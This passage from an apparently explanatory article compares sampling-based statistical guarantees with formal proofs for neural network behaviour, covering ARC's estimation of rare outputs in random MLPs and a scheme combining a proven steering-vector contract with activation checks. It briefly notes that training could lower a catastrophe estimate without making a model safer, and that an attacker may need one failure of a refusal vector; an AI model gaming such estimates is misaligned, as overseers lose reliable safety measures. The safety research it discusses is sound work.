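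The Alignment Research Center's latest results, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), are for simpler networks, multilayer perceptrons with random weights. The algorithms pass an approximate probability distribution through the network without running the network on any input. For example, if a ReLU's input is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, and a formula gives this without sampling. The algorithms were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and their advantage grew as events became rarer.

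Passing a distribution through the network resembles abstract interpretation, but the distribution is only an approximation and can miss some possible values.

The results also do not yet extend to language models. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that handling trained networks is essential for practical use. The organisation has announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, again for random networks. Its long-term plan, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during this training, because otherwise training could lower the estimate without making the model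 safer.

### When a sample is enough

Sampling works well for claims about averages, and it requires no explanation of the model. Gross and colleagues needed a detailed explanation of their small transformers to prove an average accuracy of 95.3 percent, although the true figure was above 99.9 percent. If one of these models gave two wrong answers on 3,000 random inputs, the Clopper–Pearson method would give a lower bound on its accuracy of about 99.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

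Sampling also works on models of any size and tests the whole system, including rounding errors. It does not need a formal definition of a correct translation, because bilingual readers can judge the sampled answers. People who favour statistical guarantees can add that most useful program analysers are unsound. For a vector that translates words in an ordinary application, a failure rate below 0.1 percent may be enough.

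The argument for proof is that it can cover every input. Hadad and colleagues found that most circuits that passed their sampled tests failed somewhere in the region around the tested inputs. If a vector is meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, an attacker may need only one such failure. Wu and Hilton make a similar point about failures so serious that even one in deployment would be unacceptable.

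The two kinds of guarantee can also be combined. Suppose someone proves a vector's contract for all activations in a set P, and software can check whether a prompt's activations are in P before it inserts the vector. If 3,000 random prompts all pass the check, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 0.1 percent of such prompts fall outside P, and the software can leave the vector out for those. If users' prompts later change, the software may use the vector less often, but the proof still covers every prompt on which it does.
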